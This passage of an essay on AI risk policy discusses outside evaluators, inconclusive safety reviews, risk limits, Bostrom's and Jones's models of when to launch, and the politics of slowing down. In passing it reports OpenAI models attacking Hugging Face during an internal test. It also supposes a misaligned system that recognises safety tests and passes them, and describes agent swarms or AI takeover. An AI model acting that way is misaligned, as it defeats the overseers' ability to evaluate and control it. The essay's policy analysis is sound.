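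Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded outside evaluators access like that of employees, as banks sometimes do for their supervisors. In response, SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argues that the evaluator METR is too close to Anthropic to be a real check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Anthropic can also end its arrangement with METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor.

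After Gyges wrote, METR published its disagreement with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold, which shows that METR will contradict the company in public. But METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Nobody has yet seen what would happen if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous and Anthropic wanted to release it anyway.

OpenAI may have faced a milder version of that situation. Rodriguez says in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that safety testers, whom she doesn't name, told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether GPT-6 Astra was safe, and that the company released it anyway. On 9 October OpenAI said it was still finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors.

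A shared rule could make it harder for a company to go ahead after an inconclusive review. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (December 2026) describes a proposal to make every developer show that its safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not said where the first threshold should be or what a developer would have to show to pass it.

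## How much evidence to require when harm may be permanent

When a safety review is inconclusive, somebody still has to decide whether to release the system. The decision depends on how bad the possible outcomes are, who has to produce the evidence, and what people would lose by waiting.

### Whether the difference between extinction and disempowerment matters

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt writes that moderate disagreement about how deadly a takeover would be, such as whether the chance of extinction after one is 10% or 90%, probably shouldn't change what anyone does. He argues that a takeover with survivors would still disempower humans and probably make the long-term future much worse, so people have strong reasons to prevent it either way.

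As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose that the chance of a takeover is 10%. Greenblatt's estimates for what follows one are a 25% chance of extinction and the death of 50% of people on average. With 8.3 billion people alive, the results are:

- extinction: 10% × 25% = 2.5%;
- takeover with survivors: 10% × 75% = 7.5%;
- expected deaths: 10% × 50% × 8.3 billion = 415 million.

A pessimist might also see a 10% chance of a takeover, but think it would cause extinction 90% of the time and kill 95% of people on average. How much worse this forecast is depends on a person's values.

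| What someone values | Measure | Greenblatt's estimates | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lives of people now living | Expected deaths | 415 million | 789 million |
| Humanity's long-term future | Expected share of its value lost | 9.3% | 9.9% |
| Self-government | Chance of losing it | 10% | 10% |

In the middle row, a future under AI rule is assumed to keep a tenth of its value. The two forecasts are then almost equally bad for people who, like Toby Ord and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, care about humanity's long-term future. Someone who counts only present lives would find the pessimist's forecast nearly twice as bad as the other, but would probably want to prevent a takeover in both cases.

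Greenblatt's claim fails for someone who thinks a comfortable life under machine rule would be nearly as good as a free one. That person would worry mainly about extinction, which is 2.5% likely on one forecast and 9% on the other. The claim is also weaker for decisions about what to do if a takeover can't be prevented. Greenblatt notes that some measures could reduce deaths from failed takeover attempts without stopping a takeover in the long run. Such measures could save many people alive today but would do little to help humanity govern itself.

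AI companies have started to argue about the value of self-government. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes Axios reporting that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand over authority safely to superintelligent systems rather than fight to keep it. Dario Amodei disputed the reporting and rejected the idea that humans should surrender their free will to AI. A voluntary handover might kill nobody, so a safety standard that counted only deaths would not rule it out.

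### Risk limits in aviation and nuclear power

Regulators in older industries state how much risk they will accept. Aviation's target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a one-in-10,000 annual chance of death as the most an industry may normally impose on a member of the public.

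In the illustration, an average person has a 5% chance of dying in a takeover. Spread over ten years, that risk would be about 50 times the British limit. The comparison shows that a 10% chance of takeover is far outside what regulators usually accept, but not what the limit for AI should be.

Older risk limits, such as those for nuclear reactors, apply to accidents that leave most of society unharmed. A one-in-10,000 annual chance of damage to a reactor core is tolerable partly because the containment building should keep most of the radiation in. The same annual chance of human extinction would mean 830,000 expected deaths a year and roughly a 1% chance of extinction per century. A limit for extinction should therefore be much stricter, and stricter still for anyone who values future generations.

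The limits also need a unit of exposure, such as flight hours or reactor-years. Those units work for aircraft and reactors because one hour or year of operation resembles another, and engineers have long records of parts failing. An AI takeover might depend on a single system, released once, so it is unclear whether a limit should apply to each model, each year or the whole development of AI. A limit of one in a million per model would be of little use while informed people's estimates of the probability of extinction range from below 1% to about 50%, because nobody could show that a model met it.

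Regulators could still borrow aviation's inspection procedure. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei proposed in June 2026 that advanced models should pass technical inspections before release, as aircraft do. Independent testers would check them for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and a government agency could block or withdraw a model. The rules would cover only the largest developers. An inspector doesn't need an exact limit to refuse a model, but someone still has to decide what counts as enough evidence to pass one.

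### Who has to produce the evidence

When outside reviewers can't tell whether a company's model is safe, a **precautionary rule** puts the burden of proof on the company, so the model stays unreleased. This makes sense if releasing the model by mistake would do permanent harm and the harm from waiting could be undone. The rule is harder to justify when waiting also does permanent harm, for example if patients die before a cure that the model could have brought sooner. A strict ban on any choice that might cause irreversible harm would then rule out waiting as well as releasing. Supporters of precaution therefore need to explain why a risk to the whole species should count for more than a continuing loss of individual lives.

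An **expected-value rule** puts the burden of proof on neither side. Decision-makers multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and take the choice with the higher total, so the decision can depend on which probability they use. The superforecasters' 0.4% chance of extinction corresponds to about 33 million expected deaths, and the 10% that Geoffrey Hinton found not unreasonable corresponds to 830 million. About 62 million people die each year from all causes. If releasing a system a year earlier would prevent that many deaths, and waiting would remove the risk of extinction, the rule favours release when that risk is 0.4% and waiting when it is 10%. Nobody can currently show which figure is closer to the truth.

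The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favour resilience, which means making society better at absorbing and correcting harm after AI is deployed. They regard AI as a normal technology whose effects will spread over decades. They think people who want to restrict AI have to justify the restriction, and that speculative estimates of extinction risk aren't enough. They also worry that allowing only a few companies to build advanced AI would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

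This is a sensible policy for fraud, misinformation and many cyberattacks, because people can learn from early cases and limit the damage. It isn't enough by itself for a takeover that nobody could reverse, if AI safety really does have to work on the first critical try. But resilience can make a takeover less likely, because an AI would need to be more capable to seize power if computers and laboratories were better defended. Anthropic's June proposals combine testing before release with spending to help society withstand biological attacks and cyberattacks.

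Developers currently mostly don't have to prove safety. GPT-6 Astra was released even though outside testers reportedly couldn't determine whether it was safe. If that report is correct, a precautionary rule would have blocked the release.

### What waiting costs

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the most detailed case that waiting is harmful. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a risky operation, who might die in surgery but will die of the disease without it.

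His simplest model considers only people alive today, who have 40 years left on average. He assumes that superintelligence would either kill everyone at once or lower death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it immediately gives a longer life expectancy than never launching it when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

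which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a life expectancy of 60, the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The 97% figure is so high mainly because of the assumed 1,400-year lifespan. The calculation also assumes that people want to maximize their expected years of life, whatever the risk. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately. The choice between launching now and never launching also leaves out the option that most supporters of caution want, which is to launch later and more safely.

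Bostrom's later models include the option of delaying launch while safety research lowers the risk. In these models, the best delay is usually a few years at most. It is short if research makes the system safe quickly, or if research achieves so little that waiting isn't worthwhile. If the initial risk is extremely high and research hardly reduces it, the best choice in the model is never to launch. Valuing the near future more than the distant future generally lengthens the delay, unless life after superintelligence would be much better than life today. People who are old, ill or poor have more reason than others to want an early launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

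The earlier illustration gives a rough idea of when a delay would save lives. With Greenblatt's estimates, a takeover kills 4.15 billion people on average. If a successful launch would end almost all ordinary deaths, a year's delay costs about 62 million lives, so the delay saves lives overall if it lowers the chance of a takeover by more than

62 million / 4.15 billion ≈ 1.5 percentage points.

If AI could prevent only half of ordinary deaths, a 0.75-point reduction in risk would be enough to justify waiting a year. For someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term future, the risk of waiting is that something else destroys that future in the meantime. If the chance of that were 0.1% a year (another invented figure), a reduction of only about 0.1 points would justify a year's delay.

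Bostrom deliberately left future generations out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In his preface to the online version, he stresses that the best timing overall depends on other important factors. In what appears to be his reply to a reader, he adds that he wouldn't endorse this perspective all things considered. He also notes that his 2003 work showed that very long delays could in theory be justified if they made extinction less likely. People who quote the 97% as his view of acceptable risk are therefore misreading him.

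### Pausing just before deployment

When Bostrom allows the speed of safety research to vary, the best strategy in his models is often to move quickly until a system is capable enough to deploy, then pause for a few months to a few years. He expects researchers to learn much more from the real system than from its weaker predecessors, especially at first. This assumes they can keep the system contained while they study it. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a pause before release would not have prevented that attack. If a system could escape, the danger might begin during training or testing rather than at launch.

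Another of his models includes safety tests. A system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time, and one with a 95% chance fails 95% of the time. The best policy is to launch soon after a series of passes and wait longer after failures. This policy is much more sensible than a fixed launch date, but developers following it could launch a misaligned system early if it recognized the tests and passed them all.

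Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early and nothing happened, people might be less willing to pause when it mattered. Research might move to less careful countries, or from civilian companies to the military. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended. Governments might build a surveillance system to enforce the pause, or let a temporary measure become a permanent ban. These are good objections to a badly designed pause, but he gives no probabilities for them. An unsafe launch could also lead to war or tyranny.

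### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In his model, a planner who wants to maximize people's well-being chooses how long to use an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year. According to Bostrom's summary, the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

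A much simpler gamble than the one in Jones's model shows why. Suppose AI would either make everyone richer or kill everyone, and a year of life at today's income is worth 5 units of well-being. One person thinks each doubling of income adds about 0.7 units, however rich people already are. Another thinks the first doubling adds 0.5 units, and each further doubling adds half as much as the one before. The table shows the highest risk of extinction each person would accept.

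| Increase in income | Every doubling adds the same | Each doubling adds half as much as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 32% | 15% |
| 1,000 times | 58% | 17% |

For the second person, even unlimited wealth would add at most 1 unit to the 5 everyone already has, so no amount of growth would justify a risk above 1/6. The numbers are invented, and even 15% is very high compared with the risks accepted in aviation. But the example shows that two people can agree about what AI would do to the economy and still accept very different risks.

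When Jones lets AI reduce death rates as well as raise incomes, the planner accepts a much higher total risk, because people might value extra years of healthy life more than extra income. His model, like Bostrom's, then largely compares lives lost to AI with lives saved by it, and its result depends on how confident anyone can be about the medical benefits.

Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended Jones's model to include pauses that make AI safer. A correction in August 2025 said that the code had sometimes missed the best overall answer and that a pause was optimal in some cases. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole, but that selfish people should accept more. It concludes that sharing a safety technique doesn't always reduce the total risk, because a technique that lowers the danger might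 persuade a selfish developer to launch earlier.

These models are useful for showing which assumptions lead to which choices, but they can't provide the missing probability of extinction. They also assume a single planner who chooses for everyone, which poorly describes competing companies and countries.

### Rivals who do not wait

A developer that slows down alone may let a less careful rival get ahead. Suppose that a careful company has a 5% chance of causing a takeover if it launches now, and could reduce that to 3% by waiting a year. A careless rival would have a 15% chance. If there is a 10% chance that the rival launches first during that year, the total risk from waiting is

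90% × 3% + 10% × 15% = 4.2%,

so the company should wait. If the rival had a 30% chance of getting there first, the risk would be 6.6%, and launching now would be safer. The break-even point is about 17%. (The example assumes that only the first launch matters.)

Competition is a reason to find out how large the leader's advantage is, but not always a reason to hurry. A leader can also make waiting safer by slowing its rivals or agreeing with them on a common limit. If a reliable agreement covered every rival, competition would no longer be a reason to launch early, though waiting would still delay AI's benefits.

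### Who wants to stop, slow down or continue

Yudkowsky and Soares want nations to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom describes this as a treaty of unlimited duration, but notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. Their position follows if a launch now would almost certainly kill everyone. At that level of risk, waiting is better even in the models that count only present lives, if safety research can reduce the danger. Someone who puts the risk at 5% would need other reasons for a ban, such as the value of future generations.

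US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders also want to ban superintelligent AI permanently and have a bill to do so, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI development without stopping it. He proposes embedding outside evaluators at each leading company, agreeing on limits among democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn more from current models, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet's computing power.

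In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on those who argue for stopping, and he doesn't say what evidence would change his mind.

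In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi objects that Amodei never explains why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or how it would discover that it can't. He also asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it bound everyone. This is a good question because it separates fear of rivals from the other two reasons. If Amodei would still say no, even a perfect agreement with China wouldn't change his position.

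Amodei proposes a law that would be stricter than current practice. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that it would let regulators block the training, internal use or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, except for safety work. Models that passed certain capability thresholds would need matching improvements in safety, but the essay doesn't give values for the thresholds. He wants compliance to be compulsory, as in aviation and medicine, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone.

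Anthropic has taken some of these steps voluntarily. It delayed the early training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for AI research, less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei wants the law to require. According to Diario TI, he describes the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

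Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI responded the same day by calling for limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz reports that they want these limits to change over time and also want shared safety standards for more powerful models.

The US administration has refused to slow down. In September, two days after Amodei's first essay, Donald Trump answered calls for a slowdown by saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), Trump sees AI mainly as a contest with China, and he and his allies dismiss the safety concerns as exaggerated or self-serving. The argument about China has some force if American developers are more careful than Chinese ones and keep control of what they build. But if an American system took over, the United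 States, despite having won the race, would lose control along with everyone else.

Trump repeated his refusal at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as calling AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need careful management, and as opposing anything that would "control and stifle" it. Days earlier, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, his administration had moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips in other countries. The restriction could make a voluntary American slowdown safer by holding back a rival, though that isn't the administration's aim.

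In September, Garekar thought that significant legislation or global cooperation was unlikely before a major incident. By the end of November, according to Lotz, the balance of power in Washington was about to shift, and calls for new restrictions were growing.
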